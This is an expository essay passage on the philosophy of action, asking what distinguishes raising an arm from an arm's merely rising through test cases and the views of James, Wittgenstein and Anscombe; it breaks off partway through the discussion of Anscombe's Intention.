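# Raising an Arm and an Arm's Moving: How Intentional Action Differs from Mere Event

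## The problem and the cases that test it

The philosophy of action studies what people do, as distinct from what merely happens to them. The usual example is an arm moving, because a movement that simple leaves very little else to argue about. Suppose two people each have one arm in the air. The first lowers hers. The second is waiting for shoulder surgery, and an injection has left the arm numb and limp, so it falls when the nurse holding it up lets go. The two arms follow much the same path, but only the first person has done something. The problem is to say what that difference consists in.

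Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left over if one subtracts the fact that an arm goes up from the fact that someone raises it, and most philosophers take the problem in this form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the common reading of the question, which it notes some philosophers contest. On this reading, only some events of an arm's going up are actions, and the task is to find the extra factor that makes them actions. If someone tickles a sleeper and the sleeper's arm goes up, for example, that is not an action.

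The two cases raise three questions: what makes a movement an action, how the person acting knows that she is acting, and how anyone else can tell. An answer to one may not answer the others. Whether the first woman lowered her arm depends on facts about her and the movement, and those facts could hold even when nobody was in a position to notice them. She seems to know what she is doing without looking. A visitor in the doorway has to judge from the arm's movement and the surroundings, and would do worse with a film that showed only the arm. So two movements that observers confuse may still differ in a way that matters, and a correct account of the difference might not identify anything an observer could measure.

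### Terms

An event is something that happens at a time and place, whether or not anyone does it, such as a landslide, a sneeze or an arm's going up. Alvarez and Hyman point out in *Agents and their Actions* (1998) that philosophers have no agreed account of what events are. Most philosophers class actions as one kind of event, but Alvarez and Hyman reject that classification.

"Action" has a wide use and a narrow one. In *Three Fallacies about Action*, Hyman defends the wide use, on which to act is to bring about some change, so the sun acts when it melts butter and a heart acts when it pumps blood. The problem of how raising an arm differs from an arm's moving concerns a narrower category, intentional action, which is something a person does on purpose under at least one description. The description matters because a woman who lowers her arm on purpose may, in the same movement, accidentally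 knock over a glass she had not seen.

"Voluntary" does not mean quite the same as "intentional". Hyman ties it, roughly, to choice as against compulsion, so that a prisoner who gives up names under torture acts on purpose but arguably not voluntarily. He also points out that people can be passive voluntarily, as when a child chooses to let a parent carry it. A patient can likewise choose to let a nurse lift her arm. The patient undergoes the lift voluntarily, but the nurse does the lifting. So voluntariness in this sense cannot be the whole difference between raising an arm and having it rise.

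Physiologists use "voluntary" in another way, as the opposite of "reflex". In *What do reflex and voluntary mean?*, Prochazka and colleagues (2000), five researchers on the control of movement, tried to agree on the meaning of the two words and could not. Some tied voluntary behavior to consciousness and the ability to suppress it, which puts most everyday movement in a middle ground of automatic routines. Others regarded all behavior as an interaction between senses and muscles, and labeled it according to its complexity. Even the tendon jerk, the kick that follows a doctor's tap below the knee, varies with what the person is getting ready to do. For the cases below, it is enough to define a reflex roughly as a movement that a stimulus sets off automatically and that the person can hardly suppress.

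English also makes it easy to confuse actions with mere events. Many verbs can be used transitively to report what an agent does ("she moved her arm") or intransitively to report only the change ("her arm moved"). "Raise" and "rise" are separate verbs for these two uses, but "move" and "drop" serve for both, and the noun "movement" is ambiguous in the same way. "The arm dropped" is therefore true of both people in the opening example.

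### Six cases

Any proposed answer has to give the right verdict on cases where the arm's motion and the person's doing come apart, or seem to.

1. An ordinary raising. A healthy person raises an arm to stop a bus.
2. A lifted arm. Another person, or a wire over a pulley, lifts the arm of someone who neither helps nor resists.
3. A spasm. The owner's muscles contract and the arm goes up, but the owner does not raise it. Such a movement need not look like a twitch. Ogle (1863) quotes the physician Abercrombie on a man with no power over his left side, whose paralyzed arm rose with a steady motion every time he yawned, until it stood at right angles to his body.
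4. A limp arm. An anesthetized and paralyzed arm falls when its support goes.
5. A deliberate drop. Someone awake and healthy, holding an arm up, lets it fall on purpose.
6. Landry's patient. A man with no feeling in a limb sets out to move it with his eyes closed. His doctor prevents the movement, and the man believes that he has made it.

The last case comes from an 1855 report by the French physician Landry, which William James translates in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). With his eyes shut, the patient could move a limb when asked but could not tell whether the movement was large or small, or whether it had happened at all. When Landry stopped him, the man noticed nothing and, in Landry's words, "supposes the limb to have taken the position he intended to give it". The passage does not specify which limb it was or how Landry stopped it, though it is natural to picture someone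 holding down an arm. The philosopher Jennifer Hornsby cites the page containing this passage in *Arm Raising and Arm Rising* (1980).

Some of the cases are most useful in pairs. In both the ordinary raising and the spasm, the owner's own muscles lift the arm, so muscle power cannot distinguish them. The limp arm and the deliberate drop make a harder pair, since gravity brings the arm down in both. The person who deliberately drops her arm just stops holding it up, without pushing or pulling it, so anyone who looks for a special push behind each action will have trouble finding one here. The deliberate drop is also difficult for Hyman's definition. He counts causing a change as action but not preventing one, which leaves it unclear how to classify merely ceasing to prevent one.

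### Numb, or numb and paralyzed

Some nerves in the arm carry sensation from the skin, joints and muscles to the brain, and others carry the signals that control the muscles. An injection before surgery often blocks both kinds. Disease may destroy feeling but leave control more or less intact.

James collected several cases in which people lost feeling in a limb but could still control it. He hypnotized two people so that they had no feeling in one arm and hand but could still move them. They could write their names while watching the hand, but not with their eyes closed. The German physician Strümpell had a patient, a boy, who had no sensation except through one eye and one ear. When told to raise an arm and keep it up with his eyes shut, the boy did so without trouble. After a minute or two the arm began to tremble and sink, but he kept saying that he could hold it up. Another of Strümpell's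 patients, also numb, could not move his arm at all unless his eyes were open.

This limits what we can conclude from the limp arm. Its fall is not the owner's action, and his lack of control is enough to explain why, since he could neither have lowered the arm nor held it up. He also feels nothing in it, but because feeling and control are both missing, we cannot tell from this case whether the lack of feeling makes any difference. The case therefore does not show that action requires feeling. A fair test needs an arm that is numb but still under control, which later experiments on numb limbs try to provide. Strümpell's boy comes close. He raised a numb arm because someone asked him to, and it would be odd to deny that he raised it. When the same arm sank, he did not lower it, though he had not lost control of it in the way a paralyzed man has.

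Landry's patient has to be numb but not paralyzed. If he had also been paralyzed, Landry would have had no movement to prevent, and it would be much less clear that the man had done anything when he thought his limb was moving.

The example of the falling anesthetized arm seems to have no particular inventor and is best taken as an illustration. Wittgenstein's remarks on willing in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) describe someone under an electric current who says, with his eyes shut, that he is moving his arm while it stays still, but they do not describe a numb arm that falls. In Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), a man moves his arm to pump water. The most similar early cases are medical, and James retells both. One is Strümpell's boy, and the other is a patient of a doctor named Takács. The patient's limb sank under its own weight while his eyes were closed, and he wondered at its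 new position when he opened them. G. Vesey's *Volition* (1961) begins with Wittgenstein's question alongside a reference to James, so philosophers were discussing numb and missing limbs well before 1980.

### Volitions

Philosophers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries held that an action is a movement with the right inner cause, such as a desire or a volition, which is an act of will that comes before a voluntary movement and produces it. Their accounts differed in detail. Descartes proposed that the pineal gland, a small organ in the brain, opens tubes that carry "animal spirits" to the muscles, and that in human beings the soul governs the process. Hobbes, whose account included no immaterial soul, identified the will with the last appetite before the action. Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act and that passion must do it. In the nineteenth century John Stuart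 Mill still defined an action as a volition together with the effect that follows it.

According to Hyman, these writers wanted to know what causes the bodily motions that people direct, and how such motions differ from blinking, sneezing or the beating of the heart. Volitions answer that question well in the six cases. A volition precedes the ordinary raising and the deliberate drop, and none precedes the lift, the spasm or the fall of the limp arm. Landry's patient has a volition and no movement, so he seems to have exactly what the subtraction leaves behind. But this sorting is only as reliable as the evidence that volitions exist, and if the only reason for placing one before the deliberate drop is that the drop was deliberate, the theory has explained nothing.

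Locke thought experience supplied the evidence, since people find they can move parts of their bodies "barely by a thought of the mind". He went further and argued that the idea of producing motion must come from our own willing, because bodies never give a clear example of it. When one ball strikes another, it only passes on motion it had received. Hyman replies that the laws of conservation apply to human bodies as much as to billiard balls. If producing motion meant adding to the total amount of motion, a person could raise an arm only by a miracle. This reply defeats Locke's attempt to confine action to the will, but not the more modest claim that some conscious act of will comes before a voluntary movement.

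### James and the remembered feel of a movement

James looked inward for that conscious act and reported finding less than Locke had. His account begins with movements that nobody wills. As an express train passed through a railroad station, a small child beside him started, gasped, burst into tears and ran to him, and was probably almost as astonished at his own behavior as at the train. James argues that people have to learn from such movements what their bodies can do before they can will any of it. Each movement leaves memories of how it felt in the joints, tendons and skin, and of more distant effects that the person saw or heard. He holds that in a perfectly simple voluntary act, the mind contains only a memory-image of this kind, which now defines the movement to come, and the movement follows it.

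Wundt, Helmholtz, Bain and Mach all believed that we also have a "feeling of innervation", a sensation of the nervous current on its way out to the muscles. James objects that such a feeling would be unnecessary, because if each idea already leads to its own movement, an extra feeling between the two makes the movement no more precise. He treats this as only a presumption, which evidence could overturn, and defenders of the feeling did have evidence. Sternberg suggested laying a palm on a table with the forefinger over the edge, flexed back as far as it will go, and then trying to bend its last joint without looking. The joint does not bend, but people think it does. Sternberg concluded that they were feeling the outgoing command. James attributes the illusion to habit. All our lives the will to move has preceded the feeling of having moved, except when we felt something resist, so when we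 feel no resistance, the idea of the movement becomes vivid enough to pass for the sensation. That would also explain the case of Landry's patient, who has no feeling in the limb to contradict the idea.

James is less convincing about patients diagnosed with hysteria who could write accurately with their eyes closed, using a hand in which they reported no feeling. He admits that they seem at first to need a feeling of innervation to guide them. He answers, following the psychologist Alfred Binet, that they are not really numb and that a split-off part of their consciousness still receives the sensations. This may be right about some of them, but it relies on the psychiatry of the 1880s and lets him set aside the patients who fit his theory worst.

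One of James's own footnotes raises a different difficulty. If you tell someone to think hard of a name, say that you will force her to write it, give her a pencil and hold her hand, she will probably trace the name herself, involuntarily, believing that you are moving her. The movement follows from the idea, as in James's simple voluntary act, yet she does not write the name in the way that the woman in the opening example lowers her arm. James could answer that she never consented to the movement, but consent would be a further act of mind, and his account of simple voluntary acts does not allow for one.

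## Wittgenstein on willing, 1914 to 1951

James and the psychologists he argued with disagreed about which experience comes before a voluntary movement, but they all assumed that some experience does. Wittgenstein (1889–1951), an Austrian who taught philosophy at Cambridge, came to reject that assumption. He worked on the will twice, first in wartime notebooks that he drew on for the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921), and then from the 1930s until his death. In his 1945 preface to the *Philosophical Investigations*, he wrote that readers could see his new thoughts properly only against the background of the old ones. This applies to his work on willing, where he kept one of his early claims but gave up most of the account it belonged to.

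### Willing as doing

Wittgenstein's notebook entries on the will, in the Wittgenstein Project's *Tagebücher 1914 1916*, date mostly from the second half of 1916. In July he imagined a man who cannot use any of his limbs but can think, wish and tell someone else his thoughts. The man could do good or evil through the other person, so ethics applies to him, and in that sense he has a will. Wittgenstein asked whether this will differs in principle from the will that moves a body, but did not settle the question.

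In October he tried a case closer to Landry's patient. Someone performs the act of will for raising an arm, but a tendon has torn and the arm stays down. One might reply that the act of will concerned the tendon rather than the arm, since the tendon moved. But if neither the tendon nor anything further back moved, the act of will would have no connection with any part of the body. Wittgenstein concluded that in the ordinary sense there would then be no act of will.

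Two weeks later Wittgenstein had concluded that an act of will is the action itself, not a separate act that causes it. He distinguished willing from wishing, because a person can wish for a chair to move without doing anything, and because a wish comes before the event while willing accompanies it. Sandis (2015), in *Wittgenstein & 'Friends' on Action and the Will*, traces the background of this view to Schopenhauer, who held that an act of will and the bodily movement are a single event that we know in two different ways.

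This view leaves no gap between willing and moving for a volition to cross. But if nobody can will without doing, then Landry's patient, whose limb never moved, willed nothing, although he plainly differed from a patient who ignores the doctor's request. Wittgenstein himself noticed a problem about time. A person can say now that she will raise her arm in five minutes, but it is hard to see how she could know this if her will only accompanies the movement. In the *Tractatus* he wrote that the freedom of the will consists in the impossibility of knowing future actions now.

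### The *Brown Book* on acts of volition

The *Brown Book* (Wittgenstein Project edition) consists of notes that Wittgenstein dictated in English to Cambridge students in the mid-1930s. His discussion of the will begins with the kind of case in which volitions seem obvious. Someone wonders whether to lift a heavy weight, decides to do it, applies her strength and lifts it. Besides the rising of her hand, there are the deliberation, the decision and the effort. Wittgenstein calls this a full-fledged case of willing, then says he chose that phrase because it is misleading. People take their idea of volition from such examples and assume that it must fit all other cases.

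In many voluntary movements, it is hard to find anything that corresponds to a decision or an effort. A man lights his cigarette, sees that his neighbor wants a light too, and holds out the match. A woman's hand moves as she writes a letter, and her mouth moves as she talks. Wittgenstein suspects that the idea of an act of volition comes from the experience of muscular effort. Yet someone who points to a thing overhead raises an arm with hardly any effort, much as she might raise her eyes to look at it.

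For contrast, he describes an arm that rises involuntarily. A person stands sideways to a wall with one arm hanging down and presses the back of that hand hard against the wall. When the person steps away and lets the arm hang loose, it begins to rise by itself, and the natural thing to say is "I find my arm rising". Physiologists call this the Kohnstamm phenomenon. Among the six cases, it belongs with the spasm, because the person's shoulder muscle lifts the arm.

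Wittgenstein thinks that in a large class of cases people watch their involuntary movements but not their voluntary ones. Someone who raises her arm sees it go up, but she cannot follow it with her eyes in the way she follows the arm by the wall. An exception is trying to draw a square with its diagonals while looking at your hand only in a mirror. You watch your hand closely, yet the drawing is still voluntary. Because the hand keeps going the wrong way, you may also start to think that you really will something earlier, such as the contraction of the muscles. Wittgenstein considers comparing this to moving a pencil with a row of visible levers through a hidden mechanism. He rejects the comparison because someone who sees the levers can decide which to pull before pulling it, but nobody chooses among her muscles as a pianist chooses among keys.

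Wittgenstein concludes that there is "not one common difference" between voluntary and involuntary acts. They differ in effort, premeditation, surprise and other ways, and in many cases an act is voluntary because of "a multitude of circumstances" rather than any particular experience. He compares this to someone talking to you with a kindly expression. If you saw the face for only an instant, without its surroundings, it might not look kindly, even though the kindly expression did not stop at that instant.

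The examples are good evidence that no experience is common to all voluntary movements. They do not rule out a common factor that people fail to notice, such as a brain state or an intention that feels like nothing. Wittgenstein would probably have said that nobody learns the word "voluntary" by detecting such a factor. Later causal theorists could accept this point about the word and still look for the factor.

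### Willing as an experience, and willing to will

Sections 611 to 630 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, which the Will Project's *Ludwig Wittgenstein's Concept of the Will* reprints together, are much more compressed. They begin with what "one would like to say", that willing too is merely an experience, which comes when it comes and which nobody can bring about. Scott's *The Context of Wittgenstein's Philosophy of Action* rejects the consensus that Wittgenstein is thinking only of James, and argues that he knew the wider dispute between James's side and those who believed in a feeling of innervation. Both sides looked for the will among the things that pass through a person's mind. Since a person undergoes whatever is found there, willing would seem to be merely an experience too.

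Wittgenstein answers in §612 of the *Philosophical Investigations* that we do not say of an arm's movement that it "comes when it comes". Someone whose heart is pounding has to wait for it to calm down, but she does not have to wait for her arm to go up, because she can raise it.

In §613 Wittgenstein admits that people can, in a sense, bring about willing. They can make themselves want to swim by jumping into deep water, just as they can give themselves a stomach ache by overeating. But he says it makes no sense to speak of willing to will, because "willing" is not the name of an action, and so not the name of a voluntary action either. He blames his own earlier way of talking on a picture of willing as bringing something about immediately, without causes. He thinks people arrive at that picture because they imagine every cause as a mechanism of rods and cogwheels, and then notice no such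 mechanism between themselves and their arms.

Schroeder (2018), in *Wittgenstein and His Legacy*, develops these three remarks into a regress argument against volitions. In steps, it runs as follows.

1. A movement is voluntary only if an act of will causes it.
2. Every act of will is itself either voluntary or involuntary.
3. If it is voluntary, then by the rule in step 1 an earlier act of will must have caused it, a still earlier one must have caused that, and so on without end.
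4. Nobody performs an endless series of acts before raising an arm.
5. If it is involuntary, it simply comes over the person, and she does not control the movement that it causes.
6. So acts of will cannot be what makes movements voluntary.

A defender of volitions can resist this argument at steps 3 and 5. Step 1 gives a rule only for movements, and the defender need not accept step 3's extension of it to acts of will. Similarly, a towel is wet because there is water in it, but it doesn't follow that the water needs more water to make it wet. Step 5 is also doubtful. A woman who raises her arm because she sees the bus coming did not choose to see it, yet nobody would say that she has lost control of her arm.

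Schroeder himself rejects step 2. He thinks it makes no sense to ask whether willing is voluntary or involuntary, and he infers that "willing" does not name any mental occurrence. This inference is hasty, because the firing of a nerve cell is an occurrence even though it makes little sense to ask whether it is voluntary.

The argument works much better against someone like Locke, who treats a volition as something the agent does and uses it to explain everything else she does. We can then ask how performing a volition differs from having one occur in her, which is the original problem, now about volitions rather than arm movements. A theory that takes the cause to be a desire or an intention avoids this difficulty, because nobody has to perform a desire or an intention.

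### Instruments, wishes and crossed fingers

Wittgenstein says in §614 that when I raise my arm voluntarily, I do not use any instrument to make it move. Schroeder denies that my muscles are such an instrument, though they may seem to be, because most people have no idea which muscles lift an arm. He adds that it is more natural to see raising the arm as the means and contracting the muscles as the end, since someone could raise her arm in order to contract whatever muscles lift it. My wish is not an instrument either. Wishing for something implies that it is not entirely up to me, so if I wished for my arm to rise and it did, I would be amazed.

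In §615 Wittgenstein in effect quotes his own view of 1916, that willing must be the action itself if it is not to be a sort of wishing. Scott reads §§614–616 as a criticism of that earlier view, though Wittgenstein keeps part of it. He replies that if willing is the action, then it is speaking, writing, walking or lifting something, in the ordinary sense of those words, but also trying to speak, write or lift something. This addition covers Landry's patient, whom the notebooks could not account for, because he tried to move his limb even though he did not move it.

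In the experiment in §617, you cross your fingers in a certain way and someone points to one of them. You may be unable to move it until he touches it. This seems to support the idea that the will needs a feeling to guide it to the finger, but Wittgenstein asks how you know where to direct your will once you have the feeling. You would need instructions for using the feeling, and further instructions for using those. He makes the same point in the *Brown Book* about people who say "of course I can move it now", as if they had learned from the touch how to move a finger. The experiment shows that people can be unable to move a finger until someone touches it, which nobody could have worked out in advance.

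Wittgenstein then describes how the will looks to someone who no longer identifies it with muscles, wishes or feelings but still believes that it must be something. It looks like a motor without inertia that moves other things without being moved. Doing seems to have no "volume of experience" and to shrink to the point of a needle, and everything that happens in the body seems merely to follow from it. In 1916 he had written similarly that the self shrinks to a point without extension.

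### What is left over

Next, in §621, Wittgenstein asks what is left over when one subtracts the arm's going up from the raising of it. He then adds, in double brackets, "Are the kinaesthetic sensations my willing?" Kinesthetic sensations are the feelings of movement and position that come from joints and muscles. According to the editors' note to the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein used double brackets to refer to remarks elsewhere in his writings, so the question about sensations may be more of a cross-reference than a proposed answer.

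Sensations of movement cannot be what distinguishes raising an arm from the arm's merely moving. When a nurse lifts the arm of a patient who has feeling in it, the patient feels movement in the shoulder and elbow but is not raising the arm, whereas Strümpell's boy raised an arm in which he felt nothing.

Wittgenstein writes in §622 that when he raises his arm he does not usually try to raise it, which counts against the seemingly better proposal that trying is what distinguishes raising an arm from the arm's moving. In §623 he imagines someone announcing that he will get to a certain house at all costs. Wittgenstein asks whether that person can really try at all costs to get there if nothing is in the way. These remarks suggest that we speak of trying only where there is some difficulty or doubt about success. Hornsby later argued that people try even when the action is easy and nobody would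 bother to mention trying.

### How one knows that one has raised an arm

Someone who raises her arm with her eyes shut may say she knows she has raised it because she feels it. Wittgenstein makes two remarks against treating this feeling as her evidence. In §624, he recalls the laboratory subject under an electric current who says he is moving his arm when it is still. We want to say that he has the special feeling of moving it. Wittgenstein then asks the reader to shut her eyes, move her arm to and fro, and try to persuade herself that it is at rest and that she is only having odd feelings in her joints. In §625, he asks how the person who says she feels her arm rise can be sure she has recognized the right feeling. Her only check is her certainty that she raised her arm, so that certainty cannot rest on the feeling.

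As Schroeder spells out the argument, drugs or electric currents could produce any sensation artificially. If my certainty that I am moving my arm depended on sensations, I should therefore be able to consider now that they might be deceiving me. I cannot, so my certainty does not depend on them.

This is not enough to establish Schroeder's conclusion, because people often cannot doubt things they do have evidence for, such as that there is a floor under them. Also, Landry's patient was sure he had moved his limb when he had not.

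Schroeder adds that the agent's certainty is not really knowledge, and that the concept of a voluntary action includes the agent's awareness of it. If so, everyone who voluntarily raises an arm is aware of raising it, but it does not follow that everyone who thinks she is raising an arm is right. In *Zettel* (Wittgenstein Project edition), Wittgenstein is more careful about what the agent has special authority over. He asks how I know that a movement of mine was voluntary, and answers that I do not know it but express it. That may be true of the movement's being voluntary, but other people can check whether the arm actually went up.

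### The absence of surprise

In §627 Wittgenstein considers a man who has decided to pull a bell at five o'clock. The correct description of what happens when the clock strikes is that he raises his arm, not that his arm makes the movement. Anyone who prefers the second description will want to add that he then sees his arm go up, but this "and see" does not belong, because people do not say "See, my arm is going up" when they raise it. So one might say, according to §628, that "voluntary movement is marked by the absence of surprise".

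This gives the wrong results as a test of individual movements. The man in Ogle's report, whose paralyzed arm rose whenever he yawned, may have been startled the first time. After some weeks he would have been able to predict the movement at the start of every yawn, but he still would not have been raising his arm. Similarly, if the nurse holding up a patient's limp arm says she will let go on the count of three, the patient knows exactly when his arm will drop, but he does not lower it. People can also be surprised by their own actions. A woman who has not moved her arm since a stroke may try once more to raise it and be astonished that she does.

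In reply to the predicted spasm, Schroeder agrees that many things that happen to us do not surprise us. But he claims that surprise at a mere event is always logically possible, whereas surprise at a movement is logically impossible to the extent that the movement is voluntary. The yawning man is not surprised, but he could have been. The words "to the extent" also help with the stroke patient, since she was in doubt about something not yet fully under her control.

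A reply closer to the text considers where the expectation comes from. Wittgenstein warns in §628 that he does not want us to ask *why* one is not surprised, as if there were an especially reliable source of information. In §630 he compares a gymnastics pupil, who carries out movements ordered by his teacher or by himself, with someone who watches how metals react with acids and predicts what will happen next time. We could call the words spoken in both cases "predictions", but people learn to make them in completely different ways. The yawning man is like the person watching the metals, since he has seen his arm go up many times and expects it to go up again. The man at the bell is like the pupil and needs no record of what his arm has done at five o'clock on other days.

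This deals with the predicted spasm, but it changes the test. An expectation that does not rest on observation now marks the voluntary movement, and surprise matters only as a sign that such an expectation is missing. We also learn more from the improved test about how an agent is aware of her action than about what makes the movement an action. Landry's patient had such an expectation that his limb would move, but there was no movement for it to turn into an action.

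### Surroundings

Wittgenstein's positive suggestion is clearest in *Zettel*, a collection of remarks from his papers. In §577 he writes that voluntary movements are certain movements together with their normal surroundings of intention, learning, trying and acting. A child, he says, learns to walk, crawl and play, but does not learn to play voluntarily as opposed to involuntarily. If someone asks what makes the movements of a game voluntary, he asks in turn what makes them playing, and answers that it is their character and their surroundings.

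Orders are an important part of the surroundings of voluntary movement. We tell people to come here, go there or move an arm in a certain way, but not to make their hearts beat. Nobody supposes that a child who stamps and howls with rage does so involuntarily. A child who is called may come gladly, say "I don't want to", run away in fear or give in to persuasion, but it does not come automatically. This whole interplay of movements, words and expressions is characteristic of voluntary movement. We draw very different conclusions from voluntary and involuntary movements. If a guest knocks over a glass on purpose, you will wonder what you have done to offend him, but if his arm jerked, you may ask whether he is ill.

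This account explains the deliberate drop well, in which the person only stops holding up her arm. Wittgenstein points out that keeping still, or refraining from a movement, can be as voluntary as moving, and he asks what better argument there could be against a feeling of innervation. If someone tells a woman to let her arm fall and she does, she has understood the order and could have refused it, though there was no special push.

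It works less well for judging a single movement. In *Zettel*, a man who wants to prove that he can move his arm voluntarily offers to make any movement he is ordered to make. Doing so would prove that he has the ability, but not that he raised his arm a minute ago rather than that it merely moved, because someone with a nervous tic can also raise an arm on request.

Suppose a gymnastics teacher tells a pupil to raise her arm. She understands, is willing, and has done it a hundred times, and everyone in the room expects her to do it. Just before she begins, a spasm lifts the arm. All the surroundings on Wittgenstein's list are present, but she has not raised her arm.

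A defender can widen the surroundings to include what the pupil will probably say, "That wasn't me", and the fact that the arm would have kept going if the teacher had called "Stop!" This seems right, and it separates the two movements. But whether an arm would have stopped when its owner wanted it to is a matter of what the movement depended on at the time. If the surroundings include that, they may no longer be an alternative to a causal account.

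### A real question or a false one

Most philosophers of action have read §621 as really asking what raising an arm involves beyond the arm's going up. Sandis divides them into volitionists, who say that willing is left over, and anti-volitionists, who say that nothing is, because some cases of an arm's going up simply are cases of raising it. Some anti-volitionists identify those cases by their causes, others by their context. In *Wittgenstein's Subtraction Question*, Audi describes the plausible answers since the 1950s as broadly causal, but he considers the most obvious one, that an intention causes the movement, too simple as it stands.

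Schroeder holds the rival reading, that Wittgenstein wanted to expose the question rather than answer it. He points out that Wittgenstein gives no answer, and traces the question to a general mistake about language, the assumption that a word must stand for a thing. We have the word "voluntary", so we look for an inner event that it names. Yablo, in *Semantic Arithmetic*, also thinks it more likely that Wittgenstein was questioning the problem itself, by asking how we can feel certain, before we have looked, that there is a definite remainder to find. Subtraction does not always leave one. A scarlet ball is red, but if you subtract the fact that it is red from the fact that it is scarlet, there is no third fact left that you could state without mentioning red.

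Scott's history also fits this reading. If Wittgenstein was responding to psychologists who had offered feelings and images as the answer, his bracketed question about kinesthetic sensations looks like a reference to their theories, which he undermines in the next few sections.

Sandis agrees that the question is absurd, but he notes that people who say so, himself included, keep answering it. They deny that any ingredient is missing, then say that a voluntary action is a bodily movement in a certain context, which makes the context the ingredient. He recommends asking instead why someone wants to know, on a particular occasion, whether a movement was voluntary, since what it is correct to say depends partly on their reason for asking.

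Hyman objects to the answer for a different reason. He thinks it is a fallacy to treat action as a kind of motion, whether motion with a special cause or motion in a special context, because moving something is different from the motion of the thing moved. If he is right, an arm's rising is never a raising, whatever its context, and both kinds of anti-volitionist have made the same mistake. He also complains that philosophers take nearly all their examples from movements of the agent's own body, where action and motion are easiest to confuse.

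The second reading is the stronger interpretation of Wittgenstein. The remarks just before §621 describe an illusion about the will, and in the remarks just after it he casts doubt on trying and sensation, two of the likeliest candidates for what the subtraction leaves over. But the difference between the cases can be real even if the question is badly framed. A pupil who raises her arm when the teacher tells her to still differs from a pupil whose arm a spasm lifts at the same moment, and someone who rejects the subtraction has not yet explained the difference.

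## Anscombe's Intention, 1957

Elizabeth Anscombe (1919–2001) was Wittgenstein's pupil and translated the *Philosophical Investigations* into English. In 1957 she published *Intention*, a book of under a hundred pages that most later philosophers of action either build on or argue with. Wiseman connects the book with Anscombe's ethical and political disputes between 1956 and 1958, including her public opposition to Oxford's decision to give Harry Truman an honorary degree. Truman had ordered the atomic bombing of two Japanese cities. Whether he killed their inhabitants on purpose or merely signed an order depends on how we may describe what a person does, a main subject of the book.

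According to McGinn's *Wittgenstein and Anscombe's Intention*, Wittgenstein was already working out most of the basic elements of Anscombe's account of intention while she was his pupil, but she was more systematic and asked some questions he did not. She begins with three ways of talking about intention. People say what they are going to do, they do things intentionally, and they do one thing with the intention of achieving another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention, the main task of the philosophy of intention is to find what unites the three. Many philosophers treat intention as a mental state and use it to explain intentional action, whereas Anscombe starts from what people do.

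### A form of description

In §47 of *Intention*, Anscombe writes that "the term 'intentional' has reference to a form of description of events". She thinks that someone who asks Wittgenstein's subtraction question starts in the wrong place, by taking an arm's going up and looking for something to add to it. In her example of a man paying his gas bill, a complete record of his movements might include a hand, a pen and some marks on paper, but it would not list the paying as a further movement. We describe the movements as paying a bill because of how they fit with his debt, the gas company and what he is trying to get done. Raising an arm is a simpler example. So Anscombe asks when a description of this form applies to an event.

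She also says that an inquiry into intention should start with what a man actually does, because we can usually see what people are doing and so know many of their intentions. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, objects that the way we find out about something may not tell us what it is. Physicists learn about electrons from blips on a measuring device, but electrons do not depend on the blips. This is a good objection to any argument that relies only on how we recognize intentions, but Anscombe has another argument in §19 about the movement itself.

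### The question "Why?"

Anscombe proposes in §5 that intentional actions are those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls the approach "strikingly social" because it relies on a question people ask each other.

People use "Why?" to ask for different things. In examples from Speaks, someone who says that the cafeteria is serving french fries might answer "Why?" with her evidence, that she read it on the sign. Someone who says that the lights went out might answer with a cause, a blown fuse. If a man suddenly leaves a lecture, the answer may be his reason for leaving, that he needed more coffee. Anscombe means this last kind of question. She cannot just define it as a request for a reason for acting, because acting for a reason is too close to what she wants to explain. Instead, she identifies it by the answers people give, starting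 with three kinds that people use to reject the question.

- "I was not aware I was doing that." A man is sawing a plank. He is also sawing oak, sawing one of Smith's planks and making a squeaky noise with the saw. If he does not know that the plank is Smith's, he can reject the question of why he is sawing Smith's plank, but he cannot reject the question of why he is sawing a plank.
- "I noticed it happening." A pedestrian sees the traffic lights change each time she steps into the road and realizes that she is setting them off. She knows that she is doing it, but only in the way that a bystander could know it.
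- "I jerked, but I don't know what made me." Someone's body jerks as she falls asleep. She knows about the jerk without looking, but could only learn its cause by investigating.

The man with the saw also shows that one action can be intentional under one description and not under another. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Oedipus, who intentionally struck a man and, with the same blow, unintentionally struck his own father.

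People who accept the question may answer it by mentioning something in the past ("he killed my brother"), interpreting the action ("I did it out of friendship") or mentioning something in the future ("to fetch my camera"). They may also answer "for no particular reason". Holton's *Anscombe II* quotes her comparison with someone who asks how much money I have in my pocket. "None" is an answer to that question. But "for no particular reason" does not always make sense. If a man collected all the green books in his house, spread them carefully on the roof and said he had no particular reason, we would not understand him.

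*Anscombe's Intentions*, a comparison of the book's editions, notes a small change at the start of §6. In 1957 Anscombe set out to "justify" her account of intentional action, but in 1963 only to "clarify" it. The weaker word suits her method better, because a list of answers can help readers recognize a question they already know how to ask, but it would not convince someone who doubted that the question existed.

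### Knowledge without observation

Anscombe needs to distinguish what a person knows by observation from what she knows without it. Her main example in §8 is the position of one's limbs. A woman sitting with one knee bent can usually say that it is bent without looking. She does not rely on a tingle in the knee the way she might rely on a smell to tell that something is burning. Knowledge without observation is knowledge a person has without looking and without relying on sensations she could describe separately from what she knows.

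Anscombe counts people's awareness of how their limbs are positioned as knowledge because they can be wrong about it. Someone can sincerely say that her legs are crossed when they are not. But Anscombe thinks people cannot be wrong in this way about where they feel pain, so she does not count being able to say where it hurts as knowledge. Teichman (2022), in *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge ‘without Observation’*, traces these ideas to Wittgenstein, who noticed that he could swing a finger slightly, feel almost nothing in it, and still describe the movement exactly.

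Holton asks whether this differs from observation. Many people regard the sense of limb position as a form of perception, and we see things at the edge of our vision without any sensation that we could describe separately. This may be a good objection to what Anscombe says about limbs. But the knowledge that matters most to her is knowledge of what one is doing, and this may not depend on the sense of limb position. Strümpell's boy could not feel his arm, but when he raised it with his eyes shut, he could have said that he was raising it and that someone had asked him to. It is a further question whether he would have known this or only believed it.

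### Involuntary movements

In §7, Anscombe says she cannot yet use the seemingly obvious answer "It was involuntary" to reject the question "Why?", because "involuntary" is as hard to explain as "intentional". She postpones her account of the voluntary until §49. *Anscombe’s Account of Voluntary Action in Intention* (2020) reports that she thought a tradition beginning with Aristotle had studied the voluntary without using the concept of intention.

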